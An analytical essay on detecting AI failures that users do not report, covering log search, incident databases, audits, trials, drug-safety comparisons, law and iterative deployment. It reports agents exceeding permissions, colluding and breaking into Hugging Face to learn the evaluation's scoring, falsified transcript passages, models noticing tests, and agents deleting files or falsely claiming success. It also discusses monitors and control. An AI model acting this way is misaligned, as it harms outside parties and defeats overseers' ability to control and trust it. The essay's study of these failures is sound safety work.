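Monitored use can reveal failures that a developer didn't think to test for. In 2026, OpenAI paused limited internal use of a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes went beyond its permissions in pursuit of a goal. On one occasion, it published a result on a public website when its instructions were to share it only inside the company.

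According to OpenAI, earlier models had usually given up when they met a barrier. Their lack of persistence had helped keep them safe, so a long record without incidents for those models would have been poor evidence that this model was safe.

After pausing access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. A monitor that approves each step separately may miss a series of steps that are acceptable individually but lead to an unacceptable result. OpenAI then reran a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious breach.

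The rerun is only modest evidence that the safeguards will catch new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had designed them with these failures in mind. The record also covers only several weeks. If staff ran 30,000 sessions in that time without a serious breach, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate would still be about one per 10,000 sessions, by the rule of three.

OpenAI concludes that the experience supports iterative deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. It attaches conditions, including close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or withdraw a model. In Christiano's terms, restricting access kept the possible harm small, and monitoring shortened the time to correction.

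OpenAI quickly withdrew the result that the model had published, but this couldn't undo the publication. Other people working on the same problem had already seen the result, and several used it to set new records. They had no reason to complain, since the model had helped them. If the model had published a password, withdrawing it would have been just as ineffective.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

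OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026, the same day its investigators connected OpenAI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

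The following sequence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed something | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who dealt with the July 5 alert |
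| June 27 | An OpenAI security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after the agents' activity caused an outage | OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed evaluations on July 7 |
| Mid-July | Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in of July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face announced it on July 16 |
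| July 19 | An OpenAI security tool raised another alert | OpenAI made the connection on July 20 and announced it on July 21 |

Customer feedback could not have given the first warning because the agents were in an internal test and had no customers. Hugging Face, the victim, was not a user of the agents, but it noticed the break-in within days and had the staff and software to investigate it. It worked out that a system of AI agents was responsible but not which model they ran on, so the detection chain failed at attribution. It therefore told the police and the public, and had no reason to tell OpenAI in particular.

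OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that on July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face about ten days after the attack began, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

The first signs appeared inside OpenAI more than six weeks before the attack. When an alert came on June 27, staff correctly identified the source of the activity but let it continue. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. As with Grok's images, part of the failure was that evidence already inside the company was not recognised and acted on.

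Better monitoring might still have helped. OpenAI already used software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the incident and now knows what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it and stops the agents. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

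The attack also shows that a failure rate calculated from independent sessions doesn't apply once agents work together. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these experiments. If 20,000 independent agents had already run without a break-in, the rule of three would put the upper limit at three break-ins among the next 20,000. But about 700 agents took part in this single attack because they could share what they found.

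METR's investigation makes the account of the agents' behaviour more credible, but it has limits. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, so they had to leave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified passages. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident, so OpenAI is the only source for who at the company noticed what, and when.

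The damage was limited. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and has responded with stricter isolation and monitoring. Developers can therefore learn a great deal from a severe failure if the first one is survivable.

Similar but less serious incidents may be fairly common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agent misconduct across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, regardless of what the law requires them to report. Some of these cases probably have the same causes as a disaster, so studying them could make AI safer, as studying injuries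 does for cars.

### What users could have reported

OpenAI has a good argument that its experience with the paused model supports limited, monitored deployment. Real use produced situations that the company's tests had not, and the company found the failures before a wider release. A public release would produce even more varied situations, so the point about real use also applies to ordinary products.

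The other part applies much less. OpenAI was examining what the model did, whether or not anyone complained. A customer typically sees the result of an agent's work and only some of the steps. If the agent exceeds its permissions but finishes the job, the customer may be delighted with the result.

An invented example illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions in one of every 2,000 sessions, and one of every 1,000 such violations does serious damage. A monitor catches 80% of the violations. Users notice 20% of them and report 5% of those they notice.

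| | Trial of 50,000 sessions | One day of public use, 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds its permissions | 25 | 5,000 |
| Cases a monitor would catch | 20 | 4,000 |
| Cases users would report | 0.25 | 50 |
| Cases of serious damage | 0.025 | 5 |

In the trial, the monitor gives 20 warnings, and the chance that anyone suffers serious damage is only about 2.5%. User reports would probably provide no warning. Once the product is public, 50 reports a day could be enough to reveal the pattern, if the developer recognises them among all the others. But five customers would already have suffered serious damage on the first day.

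The Hugging Face agents are a poor guide to how often commercial products attack computer systems. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to do so during the same evaluation. But a hundredfold reduction in the rate would not reduce the number of attacks if the number of sessions also grew a hundredfold.

The share of cases that users notice will also vary with how closely they watch. A programmer who watches an agent work may see it open a file it had no reason to open, and report it. Someone who leaves the agent to run overnight probably won't see this, and long-running models encourage people to work that way.

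## Ways of finding failures that users do not report

Patients, like AI users, can fail to recognize harm from a product they use. Someone who has a heart attack may never suspect his arthritis tablets, for example. Drug regulators have been dealing with this problem for about sixty years.

### Lessons from drug safety

Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely partly on spontaneous reporting. Doctors, pharmacists and, in many countries, patients can report harm they suspect a drug has caused. Regulators then look for reactions that are reported with one drug more often than expected.

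Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to the regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions, and compared the reactions found with the official reports. The median share missing from the reports was 94%, and 85% for specific serious reactions to specific drugs. In general practice, more serious reactions were more likely to be reported, but in hospitals the median share missing was 95% even for these. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, still called under-reporting a major limitation of the system.

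Missing most reports matters less when the reaction is rare and striking. Many pregnant women took thalidomide, a sedative sold from 1957, for nausea. It caused babies to be born with very short or missing limbs, a malformation so unusual that a few cases in one hospital were alarming. In 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia separately connected the malformation to the drug, and the manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in West Germany that November. By then it had harmed around 10,000 children. Governments set up formal reporting systems largely because of this disaster.

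Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are common in older people anyway. Merck withdrew it in 2004 after the APPROVe trial, which randomly assigned 2,586 people to the drug or a placebo. Those on the drug had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on the placebo. At those rates, a doctor with 20 patients on rofecoxib would see such an event about once in three years instead of once in six. A doctor could not notice that difference, but among a million patients it amounts to 7,200 extra events a year.

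Merck had an earlier warning from a trial published in 2000, in which patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. But the trial had no placebo group, so Merck could argue that naproxen protected the heart. The sycophancy experiments that lacked a neutral chatbot have the same weakness.

Invented court cases are easy to recognise, as the thalidomide malformations were. A slight rise in loneliness or fall in programming skill is harder to recognise, like extra heart attacks caused by a drug, because people also become lonely and lose skills without AI. To find these harms, someone has to collect outcomes from people who don't suspect anything is wrong. In England, researchers have done this for certain new drugs by identifying every patient who received them and sending the patients' doctors a form that asks what has happened to them since, so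 a doctor can report a heart attack without suspecting the drug.

### Searching the logs

Log analysis is the nearest equivalent for AI, since it covers conversations whether or not anyone complained. Dai and colleagues describe Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to discover uses of Claude that nobody had thought to look for. Clio sorts a batch of conversations into groups and has Claude label each group, so staff can read the labels instead of the conversations.

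The sorting method, k-means clustering, represents each conversation as a list of numbers, so that similar conversations are close together. The software picks a set number of central points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, and moves each point to the average of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

Because k-means puts every conversation in some group, it can hide small problems. Suppose 40,000 people ask about medicines, and 12 of them get the same dangerous advice about an uncommon combination. Those 12 will probably end up in a large group labelled "questions about medicines". Smaller groups would help, but a group of 12 might reveal who the people are. NIST's review, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), reports that Clio's developers call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity.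 The developers also acknowledge that Clio can't establish what users intended or directly observe the effects on society.

A developer who knows what to look for can instead have a model label each conversation, as the studies of invisible failures and disempowerment potential did. When the problem is rare, even a good labeller produces mostly false alarms. If 0.076% of conversations have a serious problem (the rate of severe reality distortion potential in the Claude study), and the labeller flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest, about 94% of the flagged conversations will be false alarms.

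| In a million conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 684 | 76 |
| No serious problem | 9,992 | 989,248 |

Only about 6% of the flags are correct. A person would need about 356 hours to check them all at two minutes each. Someone would also have to read unflagged conversations to find out how many problems the labeller missed, and only one in 13,000 of those conversations contains a problem.

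Logs reveal some harms to non-users. For example, a request to undress a stranger is in the log even if she never finds out. Logs also record an agent's intermediate steps, which is how OpenAI found the violations by the model it paused. But logs don't show how well an applicant rejected by a hiring tool would have done the job, or what a chatbot's user can do unaided. Developers who release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, usually have no logs of their use.

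### Searching the news and public posts

Incident databases collect failures that somebody has already made public. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to find them in the international news and lists more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database has more than 1,600 reports, which people submit from news, industry and academic sources. Both figures come from *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

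A company planning a product can use these lists to see how similar products have gone wrong. They are much less useful for measuring how often a particular system fails. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. The entry records a decision by the police, not a specific error by the software. A participant in one of NIST's workshops complained that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage". If newspapers hire more reporters to cover AI, the number of recorded incidents may rise even though the systems are no worse.

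Public posts cover many problems that never make the news. Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, used a Google language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It picked out about 575,000 that described a harm or fear involving AI, summarised them, and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The researchers didn't set the categories in advance, so unexpected ones could emerge. About 8,500 posts, for example, were about grief after a company withdrew or changed an AI companion.

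Some posts came from people whom software had judged, such as delivery drivers who distrusted the algorithm that set their pay and applicants who had to sit one-way AI interviews. Other posts described agents. One user came back to find an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another repeatedly read that a system was "fully set up", then tested it and found it had never worked.

The method still depends on someone noticing a problem and suspecting AI. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the writer, and few dealt with effects on society. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general public.

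The filter probably missed more relevant posts than the paper suggests. The researchers checked 50 posts that the filter had selected and 50 it had rejected. Their accuracy figures imply that 15 of the selected posts were irrelevant and one of the rejected posts was relevant. From this they calculate that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts, but the calculation doesn't account for the filter rejecting about nine times as many posts as it selected. If 2% of all the rejected posts were relevant, the filter missed about 100,000 and found only about 80%. Both percentages depend on the single relevant post among the 50 rejected ones, which is too little evidence to rely on either.

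Rowe and colleagues say their method shortens detection from months to days. Posts about lost companions jumped within days when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and again when it retired the model in February 2026. However, the researchers created the category for these posts afterwards, using all 18 months of posts, and OpenAI had already heard the August complaints, since it soon brought GPT-4o back. A better test would be to run the method live and see whether it finds a problem the developer doesn't know about.

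### Inviting reports from everyone affected

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a system closer to the one for vaccines. Anyone affected by a particular AI system, whether or not they used it, can describe what happened to them. An administrator combines the reports over time and acts when they form a pattern. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a charity.

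Combining individual reports can reveal which groups are most at risk, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines in the US. Early in the vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Researchers later analysed the reports together and found that the raised risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start could have revealed this sooner. Combining data has also helped rideshare drivers, whose work is managed by software. The FairFare project collected pay data from drivers and produced statistics that helped them organise and influenced legislation.

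Relatives can report too, which could help find cases involving delusions. One of the sample reports in the proposal says that a chatbot has spent two weeks calling the writer's partner a "chosen one", which the partner would be unlikely to complain about.

Counts of user reports can be misleading when some groups are more willing to report than others. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects 50 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 100 of 1,000 from another. If 10% of those wrongly rejected in the first group report it and 4% in the second, the first group files five reports and the second files four, even though the second had twice as many errors.

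An administrator can allow for this by assuming a limit on how much reporting rates differ. If one group sends four times as many reports per applicant as another, and its members are at most twice as likely to report a wrongful rejection, then its rate of wrongful rejection must be at least twice as high. An earlier paper by Dai and colleagues builds assumptions of this kind into its method for detecting unfair treatment. Such conclusions depend on the assumed limit, which somebody has to check by other means, such as investigating a random sample of applicants.

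Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A developer that ran one could fix the faults it found or ignore them. An outside body would have to persuade the developer to fix them, and would know little beyond what the reports contained.

### Following people over time

A randomised trial can detect a harm that none of its participants notice, as the experiments with sycophantic chatbots showed.

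The number of people required depends on how common the harm is. Let *p*₀ be the share of people who suffer it in a year without the product, and *p*₁ the share with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

With rofecoxib's rates of 0.78% and 1.50%, this gives about 3,500 people per group for a year, close to what APPROVe had. If a chatbot doubled the risk of a mental health crisis from 1 in 10,000 users a year to 2 in 10,000, each group would need about 235,000 people. The largest developers have enough users, but they would have to find out what happened to people outside the chat. Asking users wouldn't be enough, since those in crisis may be the least likely to answer.

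For more common effects, a developer could keep a random share of willing users on an older version for six months and survey both groups. Cohort studies, which follow people who chose for themselves whether to use a product, can run for years at lower cost. But they can't easily separate the product's effects from people's reasons for choosing it, as the survey of Character.AI users illustrates.

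Both methods are slow. By the time researchers publish the results of a year-long study, the developer may have replaced the model several times. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that even studies exempt from the usual ethics rules can wait months for approval. Researchers also learn only about the outcomes they measure, so a study that measures loneliness will not detect problems with debugging.

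### Outside audits

An auditor can find errors by using test cases with known answers, as Ontario's evaluators did with AI scribes.

Audits are also one of the few ways to examine decisions about people who can't tell whether software treated them fairly. An auditor could send a hiring tool 2,000 invented applications, then the same 2,000 with a career break added. Suppose the tool passes 20% of the applications without a break and 16% of those with one. Chance would typically move that difference by only about 1.2 percentage points, so a four-point difference is strong evidence that the tool penalises career breaks.

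The auditor's access limits what an audit can find. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Workshop participants also said that outside evaluations often happen only once, whereas a developer can change its product the following week. Some models have recognised that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. A few thousand test cases also can't rule out a failure that happens once in a million sessions.

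### What NIST found about monitoring

The review by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, covers monitoring as a whole. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people from a NIST consortium. It divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | Question | Example of a failure |
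|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | A scribe starts to leave out allergies |
| Operational | Does the service run consistently? | Requests go to the wrong servers |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, with good output? | Users accept false answers |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Hidden text in an email takes over an agent |
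| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | A customer uses a model for something its terms forbid |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Heavy users see less of their friends |

Unnoticed errors and gradual changes fall largely under the categories of human factors and large-scale impacts. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and prompted a wider range of concerns than the other categories. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. Participants wanted to know how people change their behaviour as they use a system, and whether the users are children, elderly people or doctors, since that affects how much is at stake. They also warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

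The review found no settled way to measure large-scale benefits to people's lives. Incident reports don't solve this problem, because a harm spread thinly over thousands of people may be impossible to observe in any one of them.

The review collects opinions, so it can't show how common or serious these problems are. Its literature search also ended in June 2025, before the large studies of Claude conversations and of delusional spirals. Those studies fill part of the gap in human factors, but neither can show what happened to people who stopped talking to the chatbot.

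### What the law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to monitor how those systems perform after sale. High-risk systems include tools for hiring or credit scoring and safety components in medical devices. Article 73 requires the companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them.

These duties may have little practical effect for another year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 weren't postponed and have formally applied since August 2026, but they probably cover almost no systems yet because the regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to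 publish guidance on monitoring plans. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, so a hiring tool launched this year could remain exempt from the monitoring duties for much longer.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

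For high-risk systems, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Discriminatory loan approvals can count as a breach of rights, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

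California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models and defines incidents much more narrowly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a "critical safety incident" includes a catastrophe, or a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

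The California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets members of the public report incidents, but it exempts the reports from public-records requests. The state must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

Both definitions leave out gradual effects on belief and dependence. A programmer who slowly forgets how to debug has not had an incident under either definition, and couldn't give the date that California's report requires. If someone dies after months of delusional conversations, the death might count under EU law, but the earlier conversations would not.

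The definitions also leave out most unnoticed errors. A false diagnosis in a medical record becomes reportable in the EU only once it has caused serious harm, and the deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of it. EU law partly covers harms to non-users, through fundamental rights, but California law hardly covers them. Both laws cover rare, severe actions, mostly after the damage is done. California's law also covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

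Article 72 could eventually matter more than either definition, because it requires companies to look for problems. How many they find will depend on whether a monitoring plan can rely on complaints alone.

### Comparing the methods and their costs

The table gives a rough judgment of what each method can do for the four classes of failure.

| Method | Errors users do not notice | Harms to non-users | Gradual effects | Rare severe actions |
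|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log analysis | Strong, unless the AI grader makes the same mistake | Only those visible in the log | Partial: finds signs in single conversations | Strong for near misses, if someone acts on them |
| Incident databases | Weak | Only those that make the news | Extreme cases only | After the harm |
| Public posts | Only errors that people later discover | Partial, if the victim suspects AI | Partial, often after the user has recovered | Some near misses |
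| Aggregated individual reports | Weak | Strong, if victims know a system affected them | Partial, through relatives | Mostly after the harm |
| Trials and cohort studies | Strong, if researchers check the answers | Weak: most participants are users | Strongest | Weak: too few cases |
| Outside audits | Strong for the errors they test | Strong for decisions such as hiring | Weak: usually too short | Partial |
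| Legal incident reports | Weak | Partial in the EU | Almost none | Mostly after the harm |

Log analysis looks good in this table, but it intrudes most on users' privacy. Rowe and colleagues describe someone who had discussed intrusive thoughts with a chatbot, then deleted the conversations and the account, and was still terrified that the chats would leak. If people like this stop confiding in chatbots because a company searches the logs, the company can no longer learn about the users it most needs to understand. Sharing logs with outside researchers is even harder. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that companies can't legally share some personal data without consent, and that the times and details in an incident report can identify a user even without a name.

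The computing cost depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, each about 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a small model can read a million tokens for $0.10. Reading everything would cost $20,000 a day, or $7.3 million a year. Reading a random 1% sample would cost $73,000 a year and still include about 760 cases a day of a problem that affects 0.076% of conversations. But if a failure happens once in ten million conversations, the sample would include about one case every ten days, and finding the others promptly would require reading everything. Agent sessions can be far longer than conversations, which makes them more expensive to read. Trials and audits also need skilled people, and workshop participants said such people were hard to hire.

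Developers have some reason to pay for a search for unreported failures. Finding a fault early can prevent a lawsuit or a scandal, and the logs used in the search also help them improve the product. But customers rarely ask for monitoring of harms they haven't noticed, and some workshop participants doubted that anyone would pay for it without such demand. A law that requires companies to report only the incidents they know about can even discourage them from searching, since each discovery brings paperwork and possible liability. Publishing the results can also expose a developer to criticism that its competitors avoid. Anthropic's study gave journalists a figure for how often conversations with Claude risked seriously distorting a user's view of reality, but they have no such figure for a competitor that never measured it.

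## What a record of corrected failures can and cannot show

Developers can point to many failures they found and corrected. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and Anthropic repaired Claude Code after users complained. Many people in the industry conclude from this record that releasing AI systems and fixing what goes wrong has worked so far, so developers can trust the process with stronger systems.

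The record is good evidence that developers can fix many of the failures they find. But it includes only failures that somebody found, so it can't show how many are missing. Trusting the process with stronger systems also assumes that people will keep finding failures at the same rate.

### The apparent and overall fix rates

The apparent fix rate is the share of detected failures that the developer corrected, and the overall fix rate is the share of all failures that it corrected. The hypothetical numbers below describe a developer that relies on user feedback. Each failure is a distinct fault, such as a tendency to make up page numbers, and may occur thousands of times.

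| Kind of failure | Failures | Share detected | Share of those fixed | Number detected | Number fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 100 | 90% | 95% | 90 | 85.5 |
| Errors users do not notice | 200 | 12% | 80% | 24 | 19.2 |
| Harms to non-users | 50 | 20% | 70% | 10 | 7 |
| Gradual effects | 30 | 5% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| All | 380 | 33% | 90% | 125.5 | 112.45 |

The developer has fixed about 112 of the 125 failures it knows about, an apparent fix rate of 90%. But there were 380 failures in total, so the overall fix rate is 30%. The developer could publish the 90% figure in good faith, because it has no way of knowing the total.

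The two rates have a simple relationship:

overall fix rate = apparent fix rate × share of failures detected

In the example, 0.90 × 0.33 is about 0.30.

The apparent rate also overstates the share of missed failures that the developer would fix if it found them. Most of the failures it detects are obvious, and those are easier to fix. If it found all 380 failures and fixed each kind at the same rate as before, it would fix 305, or 80%.

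Changing the inputs shows what would bring the two rates together.

| Change to the example | Apparent fix rate | Overall fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 30% |
| The developer fixes everything it detects | 100% | 33% |
| It detects 60% of the errors users do not notice | 85% | 50% |
| It detects 90% of every kind of failure | 80% | 72% |
| The last three kinds are a tenth as common | 94% | 69% |

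Better engineering barely helps, because the developer was already fixing most of the errors it found. Searching for unnoticed errors helps far more, but it lowers the apparent fix rate from 90% to 85%, because those errors are harder to fix. Anyone who ranked companies by apparent fix rate would therefore put this developer below a competitor that had never searched for them.

The last row might describe a tool whose mistakes usually show up quickly, such as one that writes code people run straight away. For such a tool, the record is a better guide, though it still gives too favorable a picture.

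A defender of iterative deployment can rightly object that these numbers were chosen to favor the argument. Nobody knows the real ones. An apparent correction rate of 90% is compatible with an overall rate of almost anything from zero to 90%, so the record alone doesn't show whether a developer is doing well or badly.

### Severity and delay

A simple count gives a garbled table the same weight as a false diagnosis. Suppose instead that an obvious fault does one unit of harm, an unnoticed error three, a harm to a non-user five and a gradual effect ten. The 380 failures then do 1,250 units of harm, and the developer's fixes deal with about 186 of those units, or 15%.

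Other weights give a very different answer. If an obvious fault does ten units of harm and every other failure does one, the figure is 69%. These weights are plausible, since a fault that locks people out of their work can be expensive and many unnoticed errors are trivial. People also tend to look for a cause when harm is serious.

The example leaves out rare actions with severe consequences because a single one could outweigh everything else. If one fault causing 1,000 units of harm were added to the first set of weights, the developer's fixes would deal with 8% of the total harm if it missed that fault and 53% if it found and fixed the fault in time. The developer's success with the other 380 faults is very little evidence about whether it would fix this one in time.

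The record also leaves out recent faults that cause harm slowly, because their damage has not yet appeared. A developer that steadily introduces ten faults a year, each of which takes four years to do visible damage, will have introduced 60 after six years, but only the 20 from the first two years will have surfaced. If it has fixed 18 of those, its apparent fix rate is again 90%, but its overall rate is 30%.

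The delay matters more when the number of new faults is growing. If that number doubled every year, the developer would have introduced 630 faults by the end of the sixth year, and only 30 would have surfaced. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nobody has much more than four years of evidence about what happens when huge numbers of people talk to chatbots. Much of that evidence concerns models that developers have since replaced.

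### Estimating the failures nobody found

A developer can sometimes estimate how many failures it has missed by comparing two independent ways of finding them. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose user reports reveal 60 faults in a product, log analysis of the same months reveals 40, and 20 faults appear on both lists. User reports found 20 of the 40 faults that log analysis found, so they seem to find about half of all faults. If 60 is about half, the total is about 120:

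total ≈ (60 × 40) / 20 = 120

Together the two channels found 80 different faults (60 + 40 − 20), which leaves about 40 that neither has found. With numbers this small, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 90 to 146, leaving between about 10 and 66 faults unfound.

A more serious difficulty is that some faults are easier to find than others through any channel. A product might have 50 conspicuous faults and 250 obscure ones. User reports reveal 40 of the conspicuous faults and 20 of the obscure ones, and log analysis reveals 30 and 10. Even if the two channels work independently on each kind, about 25 faults will appear on both lists, nearly all of them conspicuous. The formula then gives a total of 96 instead of 300. Having found about 75 distinct faults, the developer would think it had missed about 21 when it had missed 225.

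Faults that neither channel can reveal don't affect the estimate. If the product also causes 200 different losses of skill, which nobody complains about and no transcript records, the developer will still have lists of 60 and 40 with 20 in common, and still estimate 120.

The estimate can also be too high. If users mostly report frozen screens while log analysis targets false statements, the lists might share only two faults, and the formula would give 1,200. The developer also has to decide whether descriptions such as "It made up a source" and "false citation in medical answer" refer to the same fault.

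The choice of channels therefore matters a great deal. Complaints pair poorly with public posts or with a log search for annoyed users, because all three depend on somebody noticing a problem. Pairing user reports with an audit that uses known answers would be better, since an auditor doesn't need a user to react.

Another approach is to test one channel directly. To test a search of its logs, a developer could add 100 artificial transcripts with known failures and count how many the search finds. If it finds 70, it probably catches about 70% of failures like those. But the test can't cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

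### Not knowing what to look for

Wentworth built much of his case against relying on trial and error around that last difficulty. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he imagines asking a future AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works as intended, so he puts the plans online. Someone could also turn the design into a bomb, but he never asked about that, and the AI had no reason to mention it.

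Every user of that generator would give it a top rating. Wentworth accepts that testing can draw attention to a problem people have ignored, but only if the problem happens during the test. He also doesn't think people can simply ask an AI what to worry about. He compares them to a medieval lord who watches a stranger make gunpowder. If one AI warned the lord that the powder would explode and another told him that the process was a ritual that let the stranger spy on his defences from afar, he wouldn't know enough to tell which to believe.

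His historical example is leaded petrol, whose harm would have shown up only in a large test lasting decades. Drivers had good reason to like it, but the lead damaged the brains of people who breathed it in, including people who had never owned a car. Nobody could have complained about this, because nobody could tell that they were slightly less intelligent than they would otherwise have been.

Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when it was first added to petrol, and several workers died in 1924 while making the additive. A US government committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers over a few months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer and wider use might prove harmful. Sales resumed in 1926. In 1979 researchers reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth did worse on intelligence tests, and the US banned leaded petrol for road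 vehicles in 1996.

So some people knew what to look for seventy years before the ban, but they lacked long-term measurements, and for decades nobody with the power to act insisted on getting them. This makes leaded petrol a slightly more hopeful comparison for AI than Wentworth intended, because a developer that suspects a slow harm can start measuring it now. It gives no more reason for hope about user feedback, since drivers' opinions of the petrol would have been useless in any decade.

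Wentworth divides the future into worlds where trial and error is enough to make AI safe and worlds where it isn't, and thinks researchers should concentrate on the second. The usual objection is that this is a false choice, because detection is a matter of degree. In the invented example, finding more of the unnoticed errors raised the overall fix rate from 30% to 50%, which is an improvement but still leaves half the errors unfixed.

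The objection is sound, and it partly supports the use of user feedback, since complaints raise the detection rate for faults that users can notice. But it doesn't establish how much detection is enough. Correcting half of all faults might be tolerable for a product that summarises meetings, while correcting 99% might not be if one missed fault could cause irreversible harm to millions of people.

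Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, also thinks Wentworth is too certain. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), he asks whether an extremely careful team could start with a fairly controllable AI and improve it step by step until it reliably accepted correction. He guesses that sudden jumps in ability have a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception a 50% chance, and confusion about the goal a 70% chance. The chance of avoiding all three is then 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He describes these numbers as thinking out loud and would not recommend the attempt, but he doesn't believe anyone can know in advance that it would fail.

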